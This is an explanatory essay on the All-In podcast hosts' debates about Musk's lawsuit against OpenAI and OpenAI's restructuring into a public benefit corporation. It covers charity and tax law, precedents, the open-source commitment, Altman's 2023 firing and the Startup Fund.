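# The All-In Podcast on Musk v. OpenAI and OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

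## The podcast, the lawsuit and OpenAI's changes of structure

All-In is a weekly podcast in which four technology investors discuss business, technology and politics. It started in 2020 and offers commentary rather than reporting. The hosts are friends, and they often know the people they discuss. Chamath Palihapitiya was an early Facebook executive and runs the investment firm Social Capital. Jason Calacanis, who usually moderates, is an entrepreneur and early-stage investor who backed Uber. David Sacks, a former PayPal executive and venture capitalist, has advised President Trump on AI. David Friedberg founded the Climate Corporation, a farm-data company that Monsanto bought, and later turned to agricultural biotechnology.

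Since March 2024 the four hosts have repeatedly discussed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They argue over whether an organisation that began as a charity may turn into a business, and whether Elon Musk, who helped found and fund it, has a good legal complaint against the people who changed it. Musk was their guest in October 2025. Much of the argument depends on OpenAI's legal structure, which has taken three forms since 2015.

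### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation under Delaware law. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas) benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit of this kind has no shareholders, and its property must serve its stated purpose. Because humanity as a whole cannot go to court, Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Musk and the other founders pledged $1 billion (Murray and Andhov, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, 2026). Musk himself gave about $38 million.

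The later lawsuit arose from those gifts and relies on the idea of a charitable trust, which is a duty to use donated property for the charitable purpose the donor intended. Whether Musk's gifts created such a duty, and on what terms, is a question of fact about what he and the other founders told one another.

A for-profit OpenAI was already under discussion while Musk was on the board. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit arm or by merging it into Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board that February.

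Training large models costs a great deal, and a charity cannot sell shares to pay for it. In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' returns at a set multiple of their investment. The cap for the first round was 100 times, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. According to OpenAI's announcement at the time, only a minority of the board's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

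OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected it to fall in later rounds. By 2021 Altman was putting it in "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and eventually more than $13 billion. The cap mattered most if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale, because only then would investors reach their limits and the surplus go to the charity.

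The nonprofit's board made serious use of its control once, in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Within five days he was back in the job, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

By the autumn of 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business, and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. The campaign group Not For Private Gain describes the version OpenAI published that December as a typical public benefit corporation alongside a wholly separate nonprofit, which would do philanthropy with no explicit link to AI safety. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh both shareholders' interests and a stated public purpose.

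OpenAI dropped the separation on 5 May 2025. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, board chair Bret Taylor announced that the nonprofit would keep control, after talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of Delaware and California (Taylor, 2025). OpenAI would still remove the profit cap. In a letter to staff that accompanied the announcement, Altman argued that a cap had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. He also pointed out that Anthropic and Musk's AI company, xAI, had already chosen to be public benefit corporations.

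The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, which implies a total value of about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake has since fallen to about 22.5%.

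In exchange for its claim on everything above the caps, the Foundation got a fixed share of the equity. It also got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise from its 2025 value would make it worth over $5 trillion. The warrant restores some of what the cap used to do in the case of enormous success, but outsiders cannot easily judge how much, because OpenAI publicly describes the amount only as "significant additional equity". *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) commits the Foundation to an initial $25 billion for health research and for technical work on making society resilient to AI.

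The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, regardless of its percentage stake. This stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove them, but both attorneys general's texts use "sole" only for the power to appoint. Under the California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission clause, sell itself or its material assets, or create new shares that vote on directors (with an exception for some Class B stock).

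The two states attached further conditions, most of them about safety:

- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests out of account.
- A Safety and Security Committee stays with the Foundation and can halt the release of a model, even one that falls within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but not sit on it, and within a year one more Foundation director had to leave that board as well.
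- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of the state.

The Foundation has real powers on paper, but its board is poorly placed to use them independently. At the closing it had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. The Foundation's board may also choose to give up the Class N shares, and an attorney general who objected after receiving the 21 days' notice would have to go to court to stop it. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control "is illusory", because the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business. That is a slight overstatement, since the nonprofit's board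 fired Altman in November 2023, but his reinstatement days later lends the complaint some support. Murray and Andhov similarly argue that the Foundation controls the company in form, while in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk first sued on 29 February 2024, in state court in San Francisco. He accused OpenAI and its leaders of breaking a founding agreement that put the public ahead of profit. He withdrew the suit that June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August, adding federal claims, including racketeering.

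In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have frozen the conversion until trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch at a hearing in February 2025, and denied the injunction the following month. Between the hearing and the ruling, Musk led a group of investors in a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets, which OpenAI's board rejected. The bid was awkward for his case because he was suing to keep a charity's property out of private hands while offering to buy it. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that the judge stopped proceedings during the trial to look into the offer.

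California's attorney general, whose job includes policing charities, declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025. The same month, OpenAI countersued and accused Musk of trying to slow down a competitor. The settlement with the states did not resolve Musk's claims, because California's memorandum by its terms does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation. The recapitalization therefore went through while his suit to undo it was still pending.

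Musk kept changing his demands until shortly before the trial. In early April 2026 he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity and that the court remove Altman. OpenAI called this a "legal ambush" in a filing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). On 17 April the judge criticised both sides for their shifting positions and doubted that she had the authority to grant what Musk wanted, as Atkins (2026) reported in *'Constantly Shifting': Judge Rips Musk, OpenAI As Trial Nears*.

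On 25 April Musk dropped his fraud claims, which would have required him to prove deception. His claims against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment reached trial. Unjust enrichment means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else, and Brockman testified that his stake was worth about $30 billion. Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach of trust.

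Musk wanted the court to unwind the for-profit structure, remove Altman and Brockman, and order a payment to the charity. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) puts the payment at $150 billion, while AI Law Wiki gives $134 billion. Both sums are larger than the value of the Foundation's whole stake at the October valuation.

OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit permanently, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he could not control it himself. Its lawyers also argued that his donations came with no conditions.

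### The verdict and the appeal

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

By Goldman's account, the statute of limitations gave Musk three years to bring a claim. Counting back from the federal filing, that period began in August 2021. By then OpenAI had already created the capped-profit subsidiary, taken Microsoft's first billion dollars and begun selling access to GPT-3, a model whose inner workings it kept secret. ChatGPT, most of Microsoft's money and the recapitalization came later. Musk's difficulty was that these later, larger steps looked like a continuation of conduct he could have objected to in 2019 or 2020.

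The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form. That leaves the merits where they were before the trial:

- whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust at all;
- whether OpenAI's leaders broke it, by setting up the subsidiary or by anything they did later;
- whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves at the charity's expense;
- whether a court could order a company of this size back under a nonprofit.

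Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He is right that no court has cleared OpenAI of the underlying charge, though none has found it proved either. Limitation periods also serve a purpose, because the new arrangement becomes much harder to undo fairly if a donor waits while others invest billions in it. Murray and Andhov draw a different lesson, that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules for nonprofits.

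Musk said at once that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His prospects look poor. Appeals courts are reluctant to reopen factual questions, and the question of when a claimant should have realised that something was wrong is largely factual. Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot". Even if Musk won, the Ninth Circuit would probably just send the case back to Oakland, since there are no findings on the merits to review. As of early December 2026, no Ninth Circuit ruling has been reported, and the dismissal stands.

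A separate case is moving faster. Two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots, and a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, will hear the case in March 2027, 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), relaying Reuters. Apple settled in September. The suit is about competition, so it will not resolve the questions about the charity.

### The main episodes

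In 2024 the hosts were discussing a plan that OpenAI later gave up, so their views are easier to understand alongside the events of the time.

| Episode | The dispute that month |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Musk's first suit, filed on 29 February, is before the state court |
| September 2024 | The federal suit is under way; news emerges of OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control |
| December 2024 | Musk's request for an injunction is pending; OpenAI publishes its plan for a separate nonprofit |
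| October 2025 | The recapitalization closes on 28 October; Musk joins the hosts as a guest |
| May 2026 | The Oakland trial ends with the verdict and dismissal of 18 May |

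## Can a charity become a company? The hosts' arguments

The Oakland jury ruled only on timing, so no court has decided whether the founders of a charity may later turn its work into a business, the question behind the hosts' discussions. Palihapitiya argued that allowing this would create a tax loophole. Friedberg defended the practice, saying charities had done it before with good results. Calacanis thought the public had lost something OpenAI had promised it.

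OpenAI maintains that no charity became a company. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) stressed that the nonprofit would keep control and gain a large shareholding to fund its charitable work. OpenAI's position is legally accurate, because the 2015 nonprofit still exists and the change was to the property it holds. The hosts tended to talk about a charity "converting", and some of their disagreement disappears if one distinguishes the charity from the business.

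### The tax-loophole argument

Sacks introduced the tax argument in All-In's *E169*, recorded in March 2024, about a week after Musk first sued. He had not read the filings, but he understood Musk to have two complaints. The first was that Musk felt cheated because OpenAI had become something other than what he had funded. The second was that if people could start a nonprofit with untaxed money and convert it later, they would have no reason to start an ordinary company. Palihapitiya thought the tax point mattered far more than anybody's feelings or old emails. He called it a "big gaping loophole" and expected California, the Treasury and the IRS to want it closed.

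By September 2024, when news came out that OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control, he had turned the argument into a general strategy. An organization could start as a nonprofit, pay no income tax, use the savings to outspend taxpaying rivals, and then convert. He argued that if this is legal, everyone should do it, and that it would also work in reverse.

The first problem with the recipe is that it relies on a broader tax exemption than charities have. A charity like OpenAI, called a 501(c)(3) after a section of the tax code, pays no income tax on the work it exists to do, and its donors can deduct their gifts. The exemption does not extend to any business the charity happens to own. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a centre on philanthropy and nonprofits at UCLA's law school, explained this to the podcaster Rob Wiblin in 2024 with the example of a charity that runs a spaghetti factory.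 The charity pays tax on the factory's profit and puts the rest to charitable use.

She said the tax treatment of OpenAI's 2019 subsidiary depended on whether its activities still counted as the scientific research in OpenAI's charitable purpose or had become an unrelated business. She gave no firm answer, but suggested that ChatGPT probably marked the change, because it looked "very commercial". The outside investors had no exemption in any case. They invested in a partnership and a limited liability company beneath it, and the owners of such entities normally owe tax on their share of any profit.

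Nonprofit status also saved very little tax. Income tax falls on profits, and as far as Chan Loui knew OpenAI had not made any, so it might have owed nothing even as an ordinary company, like any loss-making start-up. Donors could deduct their gifts, but the savings were small by the industry's standards. By 2019 the charity had raised about $130 million, so donors would have saved $52 million in total if they had deducted every dollar at a rate of 40%. In 2024 investors put in $6.6 billion in a single round. They could demand it back if OpenAI did not complete its conversion within two years, which suggests that they saw the nonprofit's control as a drawback, and it is hard to see how that structure helped OpenAI outspend anyone.

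The nonprofit form did help OpenAI in other ways. Wiblin pointed out that many of its scientists would probably have gone elsewhere if it had been an ordinary company, and that its stated purpose won it goodwill and perhaps gentler treatment from regulators. These benefits would give someone more reason to copy OpenAI than the tax treatment would, and a tax authority could not easily recover them afterwards.

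Palihapitiya's recipe fails most clearly at conversion. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's registry of charities, includes the certificate of incorporation from December 2015. Under the certificate's fifth article, the charity's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and none of its income or assets may benefit a director, an officer or any private person. If the charity dissolves, whatever remains after its debts must go to another charity or to a government. The charity's directors can exchange its assets for something else, but they must get fair value, and the proceeds stay charitable. In October 2025 those proceeds were 26% of the company and a warrant. A founder who followed the recipe could end up giving away a quarter of the business to avoid a tax that a company without profits would not have owed.

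The recipe doesn't work in reverse either. Shareholders who turned their company into a charity would have to give up their shares, and the same rule would stop them from taking the assets back later.

Palihapitiya's own example points to a better argument, about price. While he was at Facebook, the company moved much of its intellectual property to Ireland, where the tax rate was different, in return for a transfer payment. By his account, a few years later everyone could see how much Facebook was worth, and the payment no longer looked right. The IRS sued, and he spent years giving depositions and interviews. The dispute was about the price of a transfer between related parties, made before anyone knew what the property was worth. OpenAI has the same difficulty, but the party at risk of being underpaid is a charity, and a state attorney general is the official who should protect it.

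There was good reason to worry that the charity would be paid too little. The law requires a charity to bargain at arm's length, as if with a stranger, but OpenAI's chief executive sat on the charity's board, and the other directors were mostly part-time. Chan Loui compared the charity's reported assets for 2022, about $19 million, with the latest valuation of the business, $156 billion, and said the tail seemed to be wagging the dog. Wiblin added that every dollar the charity failed to obtain would stay with investors and staff.

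She also doubted that money could make up for the loss of control, because a seat inside a leading AI company is so rare. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* made the objection in legal terms, telling the attorneys general that the restructuring would be contrary to the certificate and therefore beyond the corporation's powers. OpenAI later dropped that plan, so the charity did not have to put a price on its control, but it still had to price its claim on all profits above the investors' caps. The value of that claim depended heavily on the caps. Chan Loui took Microsoft's cap to be 100 times its investment, so on $10 billion, Microsoft could receive $1 trillion before the charity's claim began. At the single-digit multiples that Altman mentioned in 2021, the figure would be below $100 billion. It is therefore hard to judge from outside whether 26% was a fair exchange, which is the part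 of Palihapitiya's complaint that still holds.

Friedberg replied that if the trick were worthwhile, others would already be doing it. Anthropic and xAI support his argument somewhat, since both knew of OpenAI's example and chose to be public benefit corporations. But the lack of imitators is weak evidence, because until October 2025 nobody could be sure that the states would allow a restructuring on this scale. Founders who were tempted by the idea had good reason to wait.

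Palihapitiya also predicted in March 2024 that a court would settle the matter, because too much money was at stake to leave it unresolved. None of the claims that reached trial was about tax, so his question is still open.

### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation as a precedent

Friedberg thought his co-hosts were ignoring the emails OpenAI had just published, in which Musk accepted that the work would take billions of dollars. He argued that a charity could not raise that much from donors, so it needed a business that could offer investors a return. He cited the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, where his sister works, as a precedent.

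As he told it on All-In, the foundation dates from 1955 and spent decades funding research into cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease of the lungs and digestive tract. In 2000 it put $40 million of its endowment into Aurora Biosciences. The drug maker Vertex later bought Aurora, and the foundation added $60 million. Researchers found a drug in 2005, regulators approved it in 2012, and the foundation then sold its rights for $3.3 billion. On these figures, it made back 33 times its investment, though his argument would work with a much smaller return. The foundation used the proceeds to back more biotechnology companies, an approach known as venture philanthropy.

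The precedent does support the general point that a charity may pursue its purpose through a business, and Chan Loui agreed with that point. Nonprofits often own for-profit subsidiaries, she told Wiblin, and OpenAI's certificate defines its specific purpose as providing funding for AI research, development and distribution. If donations could not fund the research, a subsidiary that attracted investors was a way to carry out that purpose. She thought OpenAI was still complying with it in 2019, but she worried that the investors' interests might take over later.

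The comparison fits what OpenAI did less well. Calacanis objected at once that the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation had not discovered the drug itself. Friedberg thought the foundation had handed over some research that was already public, but agreed that it had funded an independent company. OpenAI's charity built its business out of its own laboratory. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation also sold its interest for cash it could spend on patients and research, while the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is almost entirely a stake in one company that it is also supposed to supervise.

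Friedberg proposed two tests for whether OpenAI was in trouble as a charity: did it own a meaningful part of the business, and did it still do charitable work? He did not know the answer to either. The hosts tried to estimate the charity's share on air from a diagram on OpenAI's website. Microsoft reportedly had 49%, leaving 51% for the charity, employees and other investors. They guessed that employees and other investors held at least 30 or 40 percentage points of that, and settled on 5 to 20% for the charity.

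The Foundation did better than that, both at the recapitalization and after its stake later fell. At the end of 2025 it held equity worth about $140.2 billion and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, according to a tax filing described by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Its estimated assets are the largest of any American charity. The comparison with the guess is inexact because nobody owned a simple percentage before the recapitalization. Microsoft held only an interest in the profits, as OpenAI made clear in a December 2023 correction to its website, and the charity had a claim on whatever lay above the caps.

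A large percentage also proves less than Friedberg's test implies, because whether 26% was enough depends on how much of the company's future value the charity was entitled to. It was too little if the charity was entitled to half, but a very good result if it was entitled to a tenth. In the same conversation, one of the hosts suggested a stricter standard, which is closer to what charity law requires. Under that standard, a stake of around 1% would look suspicious, but even with 15 or 20% OpenAI would have to prove that it had done everything properly.

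Friedberg worried in 2024 that the nonprofit might be a shell holding only an interest in a business. Its charitable operation was small. It entered 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave about $41 million that year to more than 200 organisations. Spending has since grown quickly. 凤凰网 reported that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to early December 2026.

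So it passes, though $1 billion is only about 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. Friedberg believed that a charity must use a certain amount of its assets each year to keep its status, but that kind of rule applies to private foundations, which generally have to distribute about 5%. If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, it would have to distribute more than $8 billion a year. Much of its wealth is in unsold shares in the company, and selling them quickly would reduce its stake, so a slow start is understandable. But the public has so far received little of the money that made the recapitalization look generous.

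Chan Loui would probably say that Friedberg was measuring the wrong thing. In the Wiblin interview, she argued that this nonprofit mattered because it sat in the middle of a corporation developing powerful AI, where it could check that the work was safe. Any rich foundation can pay for medical research. If she is right, the nonprofit should be judged by how it supervises the company more than by its grants.

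### Staff, intellectual property and shares

Calacanis accepted that OpenAI needed servers and capital, but he objected to what happened to the charity's existing resources. Its employees and intellectual property moved into the for-profit arm, OpenAI stopped publishing its models, and employees then sold about $2 billion of their shares to new investors (a secondary sale). Microsoft also got access to the technology. He said this was the most cynical reading of events, and that the truth might lie between it and the most benign one.

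Calacanis had asked around for organisations with a similar structure and told All-In about two. One was the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, which earned large sums from an advertising deal with Google. By his account, the IRS decided that this looked like a business, so Mozilla set up a for-profit company. All its profits went back to the foundation, and employees received higher salaries, perhaps an extra $50,000, but no equity. The other was Samasource, which hires people in poor countries to do data work. He said that it too had separate boards for the charity and the business, that no intellectual property changed hands, and that no employees got rich.

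Mozilla is a closer match for OpenAI than the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, because there too a charity's own product became a business. Mozilla is also closer to normal practice, since most of the subsidiaries Chan Loui had seen belonged wholly or almost wholly to the charity. She thought the amount of outside money in OpenAI made it very different. This limits the comparison, because Mozilla's business paid for itself, while OpenAI needed billions before it had much to sell. Calacanis put Mozilla's income at $100 million at one point and at hundreds of millions a year at another. A company that offers no equity would also struggle to hire AI researchers whom Google can pay in shares.

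Calacanis thought OpenAI could have kept its models open and asked Microsoft to pay for access or donate. This is the weakest part of his case. As another host pointed out, investors will not put billions into something the company plans to give away. Microsoft could have taken the open models and trained its own versions, and it is not obvious why it would then have paid OpenAI billions.

Friedberg answered that most of the intellectual property OpenAI now owns dates from after the for-profit arm was set up. He is right about the products that made OpenAI valuable, since GPT-3 and ChatGPT both came later. But the charity had supplied the name, the early results and the researchers, whom it recruited partly by promising that profit would not drive the work. Friedberg accepted that the transfer had to be fair at the time. He guessed that the charity's interest through the general partner,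 the entity by which it controlled the subsidiary, was meant as a fair return for what it put in, but said he had no figures.

When Calacanis said that OpenAI's people had "basically stolen" the charity's work, Sacks told him the word was too strong, because the employees had created the value themselves. The certificate does not forbid them to earn money from it. A charity may pay its staff reasonably, and the shares they sold were in the subsidiary, where outside investors had agreed to the terms. The sales would be a legal problem if OpenAI had given employees equity that properly belonged to the charity, which again depends on what the charity was owed in 2019.

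Calacanis was more confident about tax. He predicted that the IRS would have a "field day", since it had investigated Mozilla for years over much smaller sums. But by his account, Mozilla got into trouble because the charity itself was earning business income, and it solved the problem by creating a separate for-profit company. OpenAI already had such a company and, as Chan Loui noted, no known profits to tax.

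The public investigations of OpenAI's structure concerned charity law, not tax law as Calacanis and Palihapitiya had expected. Two months before the episode, Public Citizen (2024) asked California's attorney general to consider whether to seek the nonprofit's dissolution, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware later reviewed the restructuring. The IRS could also have audited OpenAI without outsiders hearing of it, because federal law keeps audits confidential.

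Calacanis said he would not have had much of a problem with employees selling the same $2 billion in shares if OpenAI had kept its models open. Most of his case therefore depends on whether OpenAI ever promised to be open.

### What OpenAI promised about open source

In March 2024, Friedberg told his co-hosts that he did not think OpenAI's mission included open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt. He said that benefiting humanity could mean many things, though there might have been some conversation with Musk about open source. Musk contradicted this in the October 2025 episode *Elon Musk*, telling the hosts that "open source nonprofit" was the exact description in the incorporation documents, which he said also explicitly barred officers and founders from benefiting financially.

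The certificate of December 2015 supports Musk on the main point, though he exaggerated. Its third article, which defines the charity's purpose, commits OpenAI to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and its fifth article dedicates the charity's property to that purpose. Friedberg was therefore wrong to think openness came up only in conversation. But the phrase "open source nonprofit" does not appear in the certificate, and the commitment is qualified. OpenAI has to "seek to" publish its technology, which falls short of a duty to publish all of it, and somebody, presumably the board, has to decide when publishing is "applicable".

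Musk also overstated the rule on private gain. The certificate prohibits insiders from taking the charity's income and assets, but it does not stop anyone from making money from a business in which the charity holds a stake.

The California registration form that OpenAI filed in 2017, with Musk listed as a director, is vaguer than the certificate. In it, OpenAI wrote that it "wants to openly share its plans and capabilities along the way". Chan Loui considered this language more aspirational and treated the certificate as the statement of legal purpose.

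How much OpenAI could withhold under "when applicable" depends on its reasons. A charity devoted to safe AI could sensibly withhold a model it believed was dangerous, and OpenAI gave danger as its reason. Calacanis did not believe this and pointed out that Meta was releasing its models. Friedberg said OpenAI closed its models to attract investors, who needed a return. He meant this as a defence, but it is harder to reconcile with the certificate than the safety argument is, because it puts investors' interests ahead of the public benefit. The best reply is that without investors, OpenAI would have had no powerful models to publish. That may well be true of the first few years, but it is a less convincing reason for keeping older models closed once newer ones have replaced them.

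OpenAI has since released some open models. In October 2025, Musk called them broken and a "fig leaf", and he agreed when a host asked whether OpenAI should open-source the rest. The certificate does not clearly require this, because a duty to seek openness "when applicable" allows exceptions. But a policy that exempted every model that made money would be difficult to defend.

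## Unusual company structures: OpenAI's board, Altman's pay and Anthropic

Sacks was more concerned with OpenAI's legal structure than with its promises. In March 2024 he told his All-In co-hosts that founders should "never innovate on structure", because it only brings them legal problems. He said they should innovate on the product instead and set up a C corp, the ordinary American company, whose shareholders elect the board.

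He had taken this view since at least November 2023, when he appeared on Calacanis's other podcast, This Week in Startups, four days after OpenAI's board fired Altman. The notes for that episode, *OpenAI Chaos Continues with Sunny Madra and David Sacks* (2023), list a segment on Silicon Valley's standard structure and why founders shouldn't depart from it. On All-In, another host agreed from experience. He said that anyone who raises a large fund hears from lawyers and accountants with convoluted schemes and needs the discipline to say no, since "it's always about trying to avoid something".

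### The firing of Altman

Sacks's main evidence was Altman's firing, which he saw as a clash between a startup and directors from the nonprofit world who didn't understand startups. He thought the directors had acted incompetently whether they had no reason to fire Altman or had a good one and failed to communicate it.

Sacks had made the same argument at more length in *All-In Podcast E155* on 1 December 2023, just after Altman's return. He said OpenAI's defenders justified its complicated structure as a kind of "kill switch", because a board with no profit motive would be there to stop the AI if it got out of control. Sacks called the result a "franken structure" and thought the affair proved that it did not work. He argued that people with no profit motive don't become noble but pursue other agendas, mostly political ones, while people who stand to profit are at least predictable.

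The other hosts blamed the directors less. Calacanis thought two organisations had been running in parallel, so the firing might have been right for the nonprofit and wrong for the business. Palihapitiya had worked with the director Adam D'Angelo at Facebook and said D'Angelo was not an irrational or emotional person. Palihapitiya was more worried about the directors' legal position. They reportedly had to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which would cut off the commercial business, and he was sure somebody would sue them over it. Friedberg was struck that the employees had got their way, and wondered whether staff elsewhere would copy them.

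The hosts all understood why OpenAI's employees backed Altman. The employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed without him. By Sacks's count, more than 700 of 770 signed a petition threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Sacks admired what he called a "textbook" counter-coup. He predicted that no OpenAI board would ever dare to fire Altman again, and none has tried since.

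The directors said little at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* quotes their announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to remove him, gave a fuller account in a May 2024 interview reported by Fortune (2024). She said that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter and that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation. After years of this, she said, all four had concluded that they could not believe what he told them.

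According to the DeepLearning.AI article *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Toner discovered that a safety committee had approved only one of the GPT-4 features that Altman had presented as approved. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India before the committee approved it, and Altman did not tell the directors. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, also had doubts about him, and she, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, began to document his actions. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, Sutskever's memo, which he discussed in a later deposition, alleged a "consistent pattern of lying".

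This account answers the first half of Sacks's dilemma, because the directors had a reason that would worry any company's board. It also undermines the theory he favoured in December 2023, when, following a Reuters report, he suggested that Sutskever had panicked over a breakthrough called Q*, which let language models do mathematics. A law firm's review of the episode found a breakdown in trust and did not trace the firing to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Although OpenAI's new board commissioned the review, its findings on this point match Toner's account.

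The vote also did not divide neatly between startup people and nonprofit people. There would have been no majority without Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI, and D'Angelo, a former chief technology officer of Facebook who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

Sacks was right about the communication. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. The directors still did not explain themselves fully. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet*, written just after Altman returned, largely agreed with the common view that the board had explained its decision and motives terribly. The board had spent weeks collecting evidence and could have prepared a statement.

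It is less clear that an ordinary company would have avoided the crisis, since ordinary boards also dismiss founders, sometimes clumsily. OpenAI was unusual because the investors and employees, who had money at stake, had no vote on who the directors were and could resist only by threatening to leave. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, the nonprofit law specialist, pointed out that the staff had moved from the nonprofit to the for-profit arm and all had an interest in the for-profit arm, which left few people to stand up for the nonprofit.

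She and Sacks therefore agree about why the board lost, but the remedy depends on what the board was for. The nonprofit board was an obstacle if OpenAI is a business that needs good management, but if someone without a financial interest should be able to stop the company, the mistake was giving nearly everyone else such a large stake in it.

### Altman's pay and the startup fund

Altman's only financial interest in OpenAI was a small, indirect one through a fund of the startup incubator Y Combinator. In the March 2024 episode, the hosts argued that this made things worse, because a chief executive without shares would look to profit from the businesses around the company.

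Their example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies that used OpenAI's technology. Calacanis said that Altman had raised the money and that the paperwork made him the owner, though OpenAI now called this an error. Sacks saw what he called a corporate opportunity issue, a legal problem that arises when a company's managers take for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to the company. If Altman had set up a separate fund with outside investors and was taking a share of its profits as the general partner who ran it, he might have taken something that belonged to OpenAI. The fund's use of OpenAI's name made the connection explicit. Sacks added that he didn't know the facts.

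The leading Delaware case is *Guth v. Loft* (1939), in which the president of a sweets company bought the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and had to hand it over to the company. Courts ask whether the company could have afforded the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had an interest in it or expected to get it, and whether taking it put the manager in conflict with his duties. A manager who first offers the opportunity to the board and gets its consent is usually safe.

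A fund that carries OpenAI's name and backs companies building on OpenAI's models fits this description fairly well. Consent looks doubtful, since *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that board members were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million fund. Altman said that he did not benefit from it. If that is true, the main problem was that he hadn't told the board he was its legal owner. No court has ruled on the question. Later that month, OpenAI removed Altman as the fund's owner and gave control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

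The hosts also tried to estimate how much such side interests could be worth. Palihapitiya recalled Bill Gates saying that a platform has succeeded when the businesses built on it are worth more than the platform itself. He reasoned that Altman would do better with 0.5% of everything built around OpenAI than with 5% of OpenAI. This is true if those businesses are together worth more than ten times as much as OpenAI, or more than $860 billion at the time. Palihapitiya had $10 trillion to $30 trillion in mind.

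The startup fund could not have given Altman anywhere near half a percent of that. A general partner typically takes about 20% of a fund's profits. At that rate, Altman would have made $315 million if the fund had grown tenfold. This is far less than the share grant, worth about $10 billion, that the hosts discussed in September 2024 after press reports that he might receive 7% of the company. The fund would have had to grow almost 290 times to earn him as much. The idea that the fund made up for Altman's lack of shares depends on the amount, though Sacks's legal point does not.

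One of the hosts proposed in March 2024 that OpenAI give Altman a huge option grant and own its venture fund itself. OpenAI did remove the fund from his control, but it did not give him the grant. Altman told staff in September 2024 that there were no plans for a stake of that size, and he received no shares in the recapitalization a year later.

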